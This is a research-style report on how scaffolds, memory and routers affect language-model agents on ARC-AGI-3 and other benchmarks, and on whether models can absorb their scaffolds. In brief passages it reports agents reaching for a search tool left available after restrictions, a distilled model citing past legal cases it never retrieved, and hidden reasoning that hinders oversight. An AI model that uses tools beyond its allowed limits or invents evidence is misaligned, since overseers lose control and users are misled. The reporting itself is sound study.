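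OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction and uses both in ChatGPT and Codex. In the Standard scaffold, an OpenAI model therefore plays without a kind of memory it had during training. Bai and colleagues found that training in a single scaffold carries over only partly to a new one, so the Standard score partly measures how well Astra performs in an unfamiliar scaffold.

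This makes the headline in The Next Web only partly right. Sol had the same two features in July but reached only 38.3%. The two models played different sets of games, but a difference of more than 60 points suggests that the model itself had also improved a lot. The rise under the Standard scaffold shows this more directly. Some of that improvement could come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize believes that leading models had been trained, deliberately or not, on material like its two earlier benchmarks. If OpenAI trained Astra on games like these with its usual memory settings, the practice might have helped more under the adapter than under the Standard scaffold. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published evidence that would settle this.

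"Absorbed" describes only part of what happened. A model's weights can't contain the events of a game it first plays after training, so something outside the weights has to store them. Training can teach the model to use a long record and to continue from a short one after compaction. The code that keeps the record still exists, but OpenAI now runs it behind its interface, so developers who wrote similar code can delete it.

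ARC Prize predicted a shift of this kind in *ARC-AGI-3*, before it tested Astra. It expected the best general ideas from outside scaffolds to move into the companies' own scaffolds, and then behind the interface developers use to call the model. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. It says the technique started as an outside scaffold around GPT-3, became an internal project at OpenAI, and reached customers as the model o1.

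By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list doesn't name the scaffold behind each score, and its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so it doesn't show whether the newest models would do almost as well with only their own notes.

The ARC Prize scaffold with the better memory is also the one outsiders can't fully read. In the Standard scaffold, Astra's notes are terse but visible. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism. The other scaffold's adapter preserves reasoning state that ARC Prize says it doesn't see.

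For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize downloaded the models' logged reasoning from every public game, wrote a correct strategy for each game, and had coding agents look for the point where the reasoning went wrong. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine Sol's attempts, which is how its engineers found the memory problem. Outsiders can't check reasoning this way if the adapter keeps it hidden, which makes both debugging and safety checks harder.

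### An instruction to stop and a rule for starting again

In a later experiment, hand-written procedures still helped agents that had good memory. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested agents built on Codex, which OpenAI says already has both of the company's memory settings. The agents could also write files and run programs. They played the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

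The baseline agent's instruction was to continue until it had completed the task. A second version, Stop-and-report, told the agent to continue only while it could proceed confidently, and to stop and report any problem or doubt. A short script answered each report, and no person read them. The script reminded the agent of its goal, suggested rereading the task description if needed, and told it to carry on. It would have sent the same reminder to the baseline agent if that agent had stopped early.

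The third version added one rule for these games, where the player has to reset the level after a failed attempt before trying again. The task description already told the agent to do this and to avoid resets at other times. Rodionov instead had the script reset the level after a failure, and told the agent never to reset it itself. The agent still had access to the reset command, so nothing enforced the instruction.

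He compared all three with a specialised agent from his earlier work. That agent has the scripted reset, sorts its observations by level and attempt, and must keep a written account of how the game works. It gets no extra facts about the games. The table gives mean scores in percent. The last column shows the share of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent that the reset rule closed.

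| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted reset | Specialised agent | Gap closed by reset rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.45 | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.81 | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.59 | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 | 34% |

The instruction to stop raised the mean by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Rodionov had developed it on these games, but it also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths he hadn't used to choose it. On Terminal-Bench the changes were small and in both directions. Most figures are averages of only three runs through a full set of tasks, so the smallest differences could easily be noise.

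The specialised agent's lead over the baseline shrank from 25.6 points with the weakest setup to 8.3 with the strongest. As on SWE-bench, this is partly because scores were nearing the maximum. As a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, the lead grew from 35% to 79%.

At every setting, the better-scoring agent also used more computation, by Rodionov's measure based on token prices. The specialised agent cost almost seven times as much as the baseline with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.7 times as much with Sol at maximum effort. The procedures may have worked mainly by making the model think longer, or an agent that reached later levels may have used more computation because it had more to do. Rodionov acknowledges that his experiments can't separate these explanations. The experiments do show that a model can have a correct rule in its instructions and still do worse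 than a few lines of code that carry the rule out.

More experience didn't always help either, since a record is useful only if the model can pick out what matters in it. In one experiment, agents completed seven tutorial mazes before the scored one and kept the conversation and files from all seven. This lowered the scores of both GPT-5.5 agents at both effort levels. With Sol, the tutorials helped both agents at xhigh effort and had smaller, mixed effects at maximum effort.

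Rodionov's results also suggest that Sol lacked more than memory. On the same public games, Sol at maximum effort scored 38.3% in OpenAI's test with the two memory settings and 89.6% in Rodionov's baseline agent. The baseline agent had a workspace for files and programs, received each board as an image as well as text, and could take up to 1,500 actions on a level. These differences make the scores only roughly comparable, but the gap is consistent with Brilliantov and colleagues' finding that the coding environment had a large effect on MLE-bench results.

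Restrictions on an agent can easily leave gaps, as happened in this study. Rodionov switched off Codex's built-in web search, but a second search tool remained available through its connected apps. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. He excluded all five sets of results in which this happened, whether or not the search worked.

### A claim of 99.95% for Opus 5

Strands Agents, which offers an open-source toolkit for building agents, claims a much larger effect. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that score for Opus 5, compared with the model's official 30.16%, and presents the gap as a measure of how much ability is wasted without a scaffold.

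The two scores almost certainly come from different games. Strands mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score comes from the 55 Semi-Private games. ARC Prize excludes public-set scores from its official leaderboard, and it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves to show how little those scores can mean. Strands does not indicate that ARC Prize verified its result. It also reports no score for Opus 5 on the public games without the scaffold, which a fair comparison would need.

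The scaffold also does more than the company's phrase "minimal harness" suggests. Opus 5 could run shell commands and write Python scripts, which it couldn't do in the official test. The code that Strands printed includes parts written for these games, such as a fixed format for lists of moves and a reminder to the model if it hasn't written one. A very high score on the public set is still plausible, since Rodionov's specialised agent reached 97.85% with a different model. But the jump from 30% to almost 100% doesn't measure how much the scaffold added.

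Strands took its memory design from *PRO-LONG* (2026), a research scaffold that saves the game's history to a log file, which the model searches with short programs. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions, *PRO-LONG* scored within two to four points of the strongest earlier scaffolds while using a quarter to a sixth as many tokens. Strands cites these savings in support of its own agent but doesn't report how many tokens that agent used.

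ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for pathfinding, combat, moving patrols and checking its predictions against what happened. No developer had written a planner for that game, so the model wrote its own procedure during the run, in code that a person can read. The log file is also readable, though the model's reasoning within each call may still be hidden. The public scores suggest that a memory can be effective and open to inspection, but nobody has yet compared PRO-LONG with the Provider Adapter using the same model, games and tools.

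## A distillation experiment: can a model learn to do what its scaffold does?

Search code adds little around strong coding models, but that doesn't show that a model can learn a search it still needs. A more direct test is to train a model that clearly benefits from a search scaffold on records of the scaffold running, then remove the scaffold. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) ran this test on small models in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. The trained models performed much worse than the original model with its scaffold, and the paper proves a theorem that offers one explanation.

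The method is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of another system (the teacher). Here the teacher is a model running inside a scaffold. The student learns to write the teacher's whole trace without the scaffold, including the proposed steps, the dead ends and the final answer.

### Brackets and boxes

One task is to write a string of 64 brackets of four types, with every opening bracket closed in the right order. For example, `([])` is valid and `([)]` is not. The other is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. To test unfamiliar cases, Gai and colleagues also used strings in which the rare bracket types became common and puzzles that tended to need longer solutions.

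The model was tiny, with two layers and about 0.68 million parameters. It first learned from correct examples, and then ran inside a scaffold. On both tasks they used VGB, a method that can undo steps. The model proposes a step, and a verifier estimates *V*, the chance that the model would finish correctly from a given point. The scaffold undoes the step with probability

p = max(ε, 1 − V(after the step) / V(before the step))

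where *ε* is a small minimum. If a step cuts the chance of success from 60% to 15%, the scaffold undoes it with probability 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 75%. If the chance goes up, the scaffold almost always keeps the step.

The Sokoban experiments also used A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of unexplored positions and always continues from the one with the lowest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of moves so far and *h* is the box's distance from the target. From each position it follows only the two moves the model rates most likely. This teacher solved 99% of the ordinary puzzles and 98% of the harder set.

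Students the same size as the teacher's model fell far short of this. Those trained from scratch on the traces did worse than the teacher's model without its scaffold, while those that started from that model did about as well as it did without the scaffold, and well below the teacher.

Gai and colleagues then varied the training. They used between 1,000 and 20,000 traces, trained for 3,000 to 8,000 steps, varied the share of correct examples in the data from 0 to 100%, and drew up to 75% of the training puzzles from the harder set. They also tried different random seeds and four trace formats. The VGB students' accuracy rose with the share of correct examples up to about 30%, then levelled off near that of the original model. None of these changes produced a student of this size that matched its teacher.

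The comparison puts the VGB students at somewhat of a disadvantage, because their teacher calls a verifier at every step, while the students must predict its output. One version of the verifier estimates *V* by letting the model finish the task several times and counting successes. It used a single completion per estimate when producing the training traces and 1,000 in the evaluation, so the students were apparently trained on a much noisier search than the one they had to match. The A\* result is cleaner, because that search needs only the rules of the game and a simple distance.

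### What narrowed the gap

Gai and colleagues next trained students with 0.1 to 11.5 million parameters, keeping the teacher's model at 0.68 million. With VGB on Sokoban, the largest students outperformed the teacher. With A\*, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student matched the teacher.

A simpler scaffold was easier to copy. On the bracket task, Gai and colleagues replaced VGB with a rule that deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier flags an error, and the student learned to write a backtracking marker itself. On familiar strings, the best student reached 97.0%, compared with 94.7% for the original model and 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier. They describe the student as recovering the teacher's accuracy here, though the original model was only 4.9 points behind the teacher. On unfamiliar strings, the best student reached only 68.0%, compared with 65.0%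 for the original model and 87.3% for the teacher. Part of the scaffold also remained, because the student learned when to backtrack but ordinary code still deleted the four brackets.

The test of longer reasoning used arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. To solve (3 + 4) × 5, for example, the model writes 7 × 5 and then 2. The problems had 20 operations, and each model learned to write only the first *L* steps before giving its answer. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each step and kept one that a perfect verifier accepted. With the scaffold, accuracy was high for every *L*. Without it, models trained on short chains did much worse, but accuracy jumped between *L* = 18 and *L* = 19. At *L* = 19, the model did as well alone as with the scaffold.

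So a model can work without the scaffold if it writes out nearly the whole calculation. But the models learned from correct solutions rather than from the scaffold's traces, so this is weaker evidence about distillation than it may seem.

### Competition mathematics

The last experiment used a real language model, the 1.7B version of Qwen3, with its reasoning mode switched off. The scaffold, called Branching, arranges calls to the model in a tree. Each call at the bottom attempts the problem separately. Each call above them reads several attempts and writes a new solution, until the call at the top gives the final answer. With four branches at each node and three levels of branching, this takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls.

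On 500 competition problems, the model alone solved about 31%, and the teacher with 85 calls solved 43.6%. The student, which had to write a tree's whole transcript in a single pass, levelled off near 36%. It kept most of the gain from small trees. Larger trees improved the teacher but not the student, which collapsed when trained on trees with three levels.

Training more of the same model's parameters added only 2.2 points, which could be chance on 500 problems. With a 4B backbone instead of the 1.7B one, the student outscored the teacher. Gai and colleagues see this as evidence that the student needs a larger model to absorb the scaffold. But a 4B model is probably already better at mathematics, and they don't compare their student with an untrained 4B model. They also generally used a tree of only four calls when varying the training, so it isn't certain that the 4B student would match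 a teacher that uses 85 calls.

Long traces are a more practical obstacle. Gai and colleagues also tried Branching on QED-Nano, a 4B model that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to write olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls gave no clear gain. A tree of 40 calls gave one, but its traces were about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window. A student could not have trained on the complete trace, and Gai and colleagues didn't attempt it.

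### A path through six nodes

Gai and colleagues suspect that no setting of the weights would let the small students represent the search. Their theorem shows how this can happen, using a problem called reachability, which is to decide whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another. A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The nodes could be positions in a puzzle and the edges legal moves.

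Suppose the edges are A→B, A→C, C→D, D→A, D→F and E→F, and the task is to get from A to F. The model only checks whether there is an edge from one given node to another, using the table of edges. The scaffold keeps a list of visited nodes and a frontier, which holds the nodes it found in the last round. In each round, it queries the model about every possible edge from a frontier node to an unvisited node.

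| Round | Frontier | Possible edges queried | Edges found | Visited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | From A to B, C, D, E and F (5) | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | From B and C to D, E and F (6) | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | From D to E and F (2) | D→F | A, B, C, D, F |

After 13 queries, the scaffold has reached F. If it also records how it reached each node, it can read off the path A→C→D→F. The visited list keeps it from returning from D to A and looping forever. If the target were E, the frontier would be empty after one more round and the answer would be no. This method, called breadth-first search, needs at most *N*² queries for a graph with *N* nodes.

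The student, by contrast, gets the whole table of edges and must answer with little or no written reasoning. The proof that this isn't enough uses three classes of problems from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The circuits can get wider for longer inputs, but their size can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Looking up a single edge is in AC⁰.

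TC⁰ also allows gates that count, for example by checking whether more than half of their inputs are 1. Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰.

NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve if it may guess, always guesses well, and uses memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Reachability is in NL because the program can guess each next node and store only the current node and the number of steps taken.

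Reachability is also as hard as any problem in NL, since AC⁰ circuits can translate every other NL problem into it. If TC⁰ circuits could solve reachability on graphs of every size, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. The theorem assumes that it doesn't (NL ⊄ TC⁰), which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. If the assumption holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every reachability problem immediately, even though one can answer every query the scaffold needs.

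A little written reasoning doesn't help. Suppose the input has 1,024 symbols and the model reasons for log₂ 1,024 = 10 tokens, each one of two possible tokens. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains of reasoning, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and see whether the one the model would write leads to "yes". This adds only two layers, so the problem stays in TC⁰. With 1,024 tokens of reasoning there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible chains, too many for this argument to work.

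### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns graphs of unlimited size, so a fixed model could still handle every six-node graph, and much larger ones too. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the number of layers needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of nodes. Their construction starts with direct edges and joins them into paths of up to two edges, then up to four, and so on. It needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ *N*⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 for about 2.1 billion. But it also needs *N*³ blank tokens as working space, about two million for 128 nodes, so it is hardly practical.

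Long written reasoning removes the barrier without extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out which problems transformers can solve with different amounts of written reasoning in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The table summarises their results for an input of length *n*, except that the second row uses the stronger limit from their 2025 paper.

| Tokens of reasoning | What a transformer can solve |
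|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do |
| About *n*² | Also directed reachability |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* |

Breadth-first search and the model it queries together run in polynomial time, so a single transformer with enough written reasoning can in principle represent both.

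Doing so may also take fewer tokens than earlier proofs implied. Those proofs could require the square of the program's number of steps. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, reduce the overhead per step to a small power of the logarithm. For a program of a million steps, that means roughly 400 million tokens instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Their transformers are idealised, and in one version the model has to get slightly wider as inputs grow. Even 400 million tokens would be impractical for a program that a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second.

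This makes the theorem a poor literal explanation of the experiments. The students wrote out entire traces, which are much longer than the reasoning the theorem covers, and the five-by-five board has a fixed size. The improvement with size suggests that the small students may still have lacked capacity in a looser sense, but a model can also fail to learn something it could represent.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes such failures. Small transformers learned to search graphs almost perfectly when the training examples left no useful shortcuts. Much like the 2025 construction, they extended the set of reachable nodes in each layer. As the graphs got larger, training failed more often, and adding parameters didn't fix this. Having the models write out the search made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled on larger graphs. Large pretrained models may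 do better than these small ones, which were trained only on this task, but a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them.

### Would reinforcement learning do better?

Gai and colleagues trained all of their students to imitate traces and ran no reinforcement learning on the students themselves. They point out that imitation is provably optimal when the student has enough capacity, but cite work showing that it can fail when capacity is limited.

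The theorem limits what the weights can represent however they are trained, so reinforcement learning can't get around it. But reinforcement learning can change how long the model reasons. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, used it to train transformers on a related graph problem, and the models' written reasoning gradually grew longer. They also prove, under a similar unproved assumption, that one long chain of reasoning can solve this problem on graphs of any size, while a majority vote over many very short chains does hardly better than guessing. Reinforcement learning could therefore take a model outside the theorem's range by lengthening its reasoning.

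Rewarding the final answer also leaves the student free to find a shorter method than the teacher's. Imitation penalises every departure from the teacher's trace, even when the trace leads to a dead end. But on hard search problems a small model may never succeed, and then it learns nothing from the reward. QED-Nano still gained from a tree of 40 calls after reinforcement learning, so the training had not made every scaffold redundant.

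Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, tried something in between and got a much better result. In their scaffold for mathematics, one call writes a plan and another uses it to solve the problem. The student, Qwen3-8B, attempted each training problem without the scaffold. A frozen copy of the same model, given the plan, then supplied target probabilities for every token of that attempt. This gave the student detailed guidance on its own mistakes, instead of having it copy a teacher's text.

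After training, the student solved 69.50% of test problems at least once in eight attempts, and 69.13% with the scaffold put back, so the scaffold no longer helped. This is consistent with Gai and colleagues, because a scaffold of two calls with no search is much easier to absorb than a tree of 85. Zhao and colleagues also showed the planner the reference solution during training, so some of the gain may come from the solutions rather than the habit of planning. The same model trained with ordinary GRPO and no scaffold reached 66.57%.

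*Harness-Zero* (2026) offers more evidence that distillation can move a scaffold's habits into a model's weights. It identifies 28 behaviours that the original model showed only inside its scaffold. The distilled model showed them without the scaffold in 82.3% of the relevant cases on average. This figure measures how often the model reproduces the behaviours, not whether it matches the accuracy achieved with the scaffold.

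In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a scaffold that predicts criminal charges by retrieving similar past cases, drafting an answer and checking it against more cases. After training, the model did better without the scaffold than the original model had done with it. But in 39 of 40 sampled responses, it cited a specific earlier case as evidence, although it had retrieved none. They conclude that the model had learned the form of the reasoning but not the contents of the case library. A reviewer can look up the cases the scaffold retrieves, but those the model cites without it may not exist. Zhao and colleagues also note that training can't replace real-time access to outside information.

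### Where the search runs

A hard search takes a certain amount of computation, whether in more layers, longer reasoning or repeated calls from a scaffold, so absorbing the scaffold doesn't necessarily save any. A student that writes out the whole tree of attempts produces roughly as many tokens as its teacher, and if it needs a 4B backbone to replace a 1.7B one, each token takes more computation.

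People don't have to write the search code. Breadth-first search takes about a dozen lines, and a model with a shell could write and run them even if it lacked the depth or length of reasoning to do the search itself. An automatic search can also produce the code, as in AFlow, one of the systems covered in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026). In the six-node example, the scaffold needs a frontier, a visited list and a loop that runs long enough, and it works equally well whether a developer, the model or another program wrote it.

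## Choosing tools: learned routers and automatically written scaffolds

The refund script from the beginning of this report chose tools by a hand-written rule. Line 2 sent any message that the model hadn't labelled "refund" to another script. The rule is easy to read, but it can send a message to only one script, so it fails when a customer writes that her mug arrived broken and the shop charged her twice.

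A learned router replaces the rule with a separate model, usually a small one, that predicts which option will do best. In a simple version, it picks the option *m* with the highest

v · q(m, x) − c(m)

where *q* is the predicted chance that *m* handles request *x* correctly, *v* is what a correct result is worth and *c* is the cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents, a small model costs 1 cent and a large one 10 cents. On an easy question they succeed 90% and 96% of the time, so the small model wins by 44 to 38. On a hard question they succeed 30% and 80% of the time, and the large model wins by 30 to 14. Training supplies *q*, but someone still has to choose *v*.

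A plain loop has no router, because the model picks from the tools described in its context. The model can deal with the broken mug and then with the double charge, so it has absorbed the choice of tool in the strict sense. Choosing between models is harder to absorb, because a large model has to read the request before it can decide that a small one would do, and someone has to pay for that reading. Noam Brown, who expects most scaffolding to disappear, said he could be wrong about routers, and his company's router has since had an odd history.

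### The router that came with GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a group of models behind a router. For each message, the router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons first. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based this choice on the type and complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard". It also moved users who had reached their limits to smaller models. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that the router learned from users switching models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness, and that the company planned to merge the models behind the router into a single model.

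Users complained about GPT-5's router almost immediately. A founder quoted by Fortune (2025) said that routing felt like magic when it was good and broken when it was bad. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told Fortune he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. The Decoder reported that others suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper models. Paying customers did at first get a much smaller quota of reasoning requests. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing. It also raised the limits, restored the older GPT-4o for subscribers, and let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking.

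According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company removed the router for users on its Free and Go plans on 11 December 2025 to "maximize choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives a different reason. It reports that in four months the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but that fewer people used ChatGPT each day because they preferred speed to better answers. This account is secondhand, and other changes in those months may also have affected usage. If it's right, the router may have been choosing better answers while reducing daily use, which was the measure OpenAI cared about. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that the company should have educated its users instead of removing the router.

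Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, but by the time of GPT-5.4 they had to turn it on in a "Configure" menu, as The Decoder reported. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both instant and reasoned answers on these plans, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). This completed the merger planned a year earlier, at least for these two modes. But users now mostly decide how long the model reasons, using a slider. On 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for both plans. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the reasoning level, according to OpenAI.

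A smaller part of the decision did move into the model. Since GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the Instant model has been able to reason briefly about harder questions without a router triggering it, and the Thinking model adjusts how long it reasons.

Some automatic switching remains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a setting for business customers that still adds reasoning automatically. It also describes a fixed rule for one Pro plan that switches subscribers to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. On the Plus and Pro plans, ChatGPT can still switch for safety. Users might not choose either of the last two switches themselves, which is probably why OpenAI didn't leave them to the slider.

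The safety switch shows how a model can absorb a skill while a separate router still decides which conversations need it. By autumn 2025, OpenAI was routing conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October it updated GPT-5 Instant and judged it as good as GPT-5 Thinking in these conversations, so the router began sending them to Instant, which answers faster.

Cost is a more lasting reason to keep the choice of model outside the model itself. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to choose between Astra, Sol and Luna according to speed, cost and how much reasoning the task needs. A model can save money by reasoning less, but it can't lower its price per token to that of a smaller model. Prices and the list of available models also change after training, so a router that has memorized them soon goes out of date.

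### A small model that hires larger ones

A developer can also train the router as an agent that makes many choices during one task. Su, Diao and colleagues did this at Nvidia in *ToolOrchestra* (2025). Their 8-billion-parameter orchestrator can reason or call a tool at each turn. Its tools include web search, a program that runs code, and other language models, some far larger than itself. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct results, low cost and delay, and respecting the user's preferences about tools.

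On Humanity's Last Exam, the orchestrator scored 37.1%, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and Su and colleagues report that it was 2.5 times as efficient. On two other tests, it beat GPT-5 at about 30% of the cost. The comparison is a little unusual because GPT-5 was one of the models the orchestrator could call. The results mainly show that a small model can learn when a large one is worth paying for. Models that were only prompted to do this job did it badly. They tended to call the strongest model too often or to favour models from their own family.

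Here a trained router has replaced the hand-written routing rule, but it remains separate from the models it chooses between. A developer can replace one of those models without retraining the router. People still decide how much accuracy to give up for each cent saved, just as they set the reward for a self-play driving policy.

### Vercel and Manus simplify their agents

If the model chooses its own tools, developers can make the choice easier by offering fewer. Vercel, a web hosting company, had an internal agent that answered questions about company data using many specialised tools for finding tables and for writing and checking queries. In December 2025 it announced that it had removed 80% of the tools. The agent instead mostly used a shell to search the files that describe the data.

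Vercel reported that the new agent was 3.5 times faster, used over a third fewer tokens, and raised the success rate from 80% to 100%. But Vercel tested only five queries, so the old agent failed once and the new one never did. The speed gain is more convincing, though it comes from the same tiny test, which Vercel chose. Vercel also credited its well-organised data files, so the same change might fail at a company with disorganised ones.

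As with the refund agent, actions taken through a shell are harder to check than calls to dedicated tools, but this matters little for an agent that only reads data.

Manus's five rewrites in six months are weaker evidence. They suggest that the company's assumptions about models went out of date quickly, but without test scores, they don't show how much any rewrite helped.

Manus says it keeps the full list of tools in the context throughout a job. At each step, hand-written code blocks some of them by setting the probability of their names to zero, and the model chooses among the rest. Price helps explain this design. Removing a tool from the list would change the text near the start of the context, and the model would have to process everything after it again at full price. For the Claude model Manus used, it put the price of reused text at a tenth of the normal rate.

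### Meta-Harness: a coding agent rewrites the scaffold

Vercel's and Manus's engineers did this redesign by hand. They looked at failures, guessed at the cause, changed the code and tried again. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave that job to a coding agent. The goal is to find the scaffold *H* with the highest average reward,

H* = argmax_H E[ r(τ, x) ]

where *x* is a task, *τ* is the record of the model's attempt at it inside *H*, and *r* is the score. The model inside the scaffold stays frozen.

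The search starts from a few existing scaffolds, usually hand-written. An outer program runs each on a set of tasks and saves its code, its scores and a full trace of every attempt, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. The proposer, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, selects what to read from these files and writes new scaffolds. The outer program checks that they fit the required interface, runs them, saves the results and calls the proposer again. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

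One search started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong hand-written scaffold for command-line tasks that scored 64.4% in that run. The proposer's first two candidates combined different bug fixes with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer identified the prompt as the only change they shared and attributed the lower scores to agents deleting things they still needed. With the old prompt restored, the fixes scored 63.3%. Three more candidates that changed the prompt or the loop also scored lower than Terminus-KIRA.

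In the seventh round, the proposer kept the loop unchanged and added a command that runs before the model's first turn and lists the files, programming languages, package managers and memory available. This version, which added about 80 lines, was the best candidate in the run and saves the agent two to four steps of looking around. Weights can't contain this information, just as they can't contain the time reports that helped GLM 5.2 in the machine-learning competitions.

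The traces seem essential. When the proposer could see only the code and scores of earlier candidates, its best text-classification scaffold reached 41.3% on the search tasks. Adding written summaries gave 38.7%, and full traces gave 56.7%.

The table compares the scaffolds found by search with the best hand-designed alternative in each test, in percent.

| Test | Best hand-designed | Found by search |
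|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets used in the search | 40.9 | 48.6 |
| Text classification, nine new datasets | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| 200 olympiad-level problems, average of five models | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 76.4 |
| TerminalBench-2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

The gain in the first row is the most impressive, but about two thirds of it comes from one dataset, in which the model predicts criminal charges. The scaffold lists every possible charge, adds a similar past case for each, and shows pairs of similar cases that led to different charges. The second row is evidence against the prediction in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* that a tuned scaffold will lose to a generic one on neighbouring tasks, at least when those tasks are also classification problems.

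In mathematics, the scaffold retrieves solved problems as examples for the model. It improved scores by 4.7 points over no retrieval, but by only 0.7 points over the best standard retrieval method. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, although they had used one of them to select the scaffold. The scaffold also helped the other four.

The last two rows are the weakest evidence, because Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks. They defend this as normal practice for a benchmark that many teams tune for, and they checked the code for task-specific text. The 2.1-point lead with Haiku is a difference of about two tasks. With Opus, the scaffold found by the search scored 1.7 points above Terminus-KIRA but below ForgeCode, whose score Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce from its published code. *HERO* (2026) runs Meta-Harness more strictly, using GPT-5 as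 the proposer and giving it no access to the evaluation examples.

Lee and colleagues see their results as an instance of Sutton's pattern, in which general methods overtake hand-engineered ones once they can search the same space. That seems fair. People often predict both that computation will replace the human authors of scaffolds and that the scaffolds' functions will move into the weights, but the first can happen without the second. The frozen model loses the benefit if someone deletes the scaffold file, and another model can gain from a copy without any training. People also still choose the tasks, the score and the interface.

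The mathematics scaffold contains the oldest kind of router, which uses lists of keywords and text patterns to sort each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or everything else. Each group has its own retrieval rule. For example, a geometry problem gets one hard reference problem and the two closest matches. A person could have written this, but probably wouldn't have tried 109 versions.

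### Scaffolds built from parts, and scaffolds grown from nothing

Meta-Harness lets the proposer rewrite the whole program. *HarnessX* (2026), by the Darwin Agent Team, builds scaffolds from small parts that attach to eight fixed points, such as just before a model call or just after a tool returns. Each point limits what a part may change. One language model summarises the traces, plans a change, writes it and criticises it, and then fixed code accepts or rejects the change. Because the parts are separate, a change to memory is less likely to break tool handling.

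Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, this raised scores by 14.5 points on average, improving 14 of them. The weakest models tended to gain most. On ALFWorld, a test of household tasks in a text world, Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. Scaffolds that make up for missing abilities would produce this pattern, though stronger models also have less room to improve. On GAIA, whose tasks vary a lot, a single evolving scaffold stopped improving. Keeping several variants and routing each task to one of them restored steady gains.

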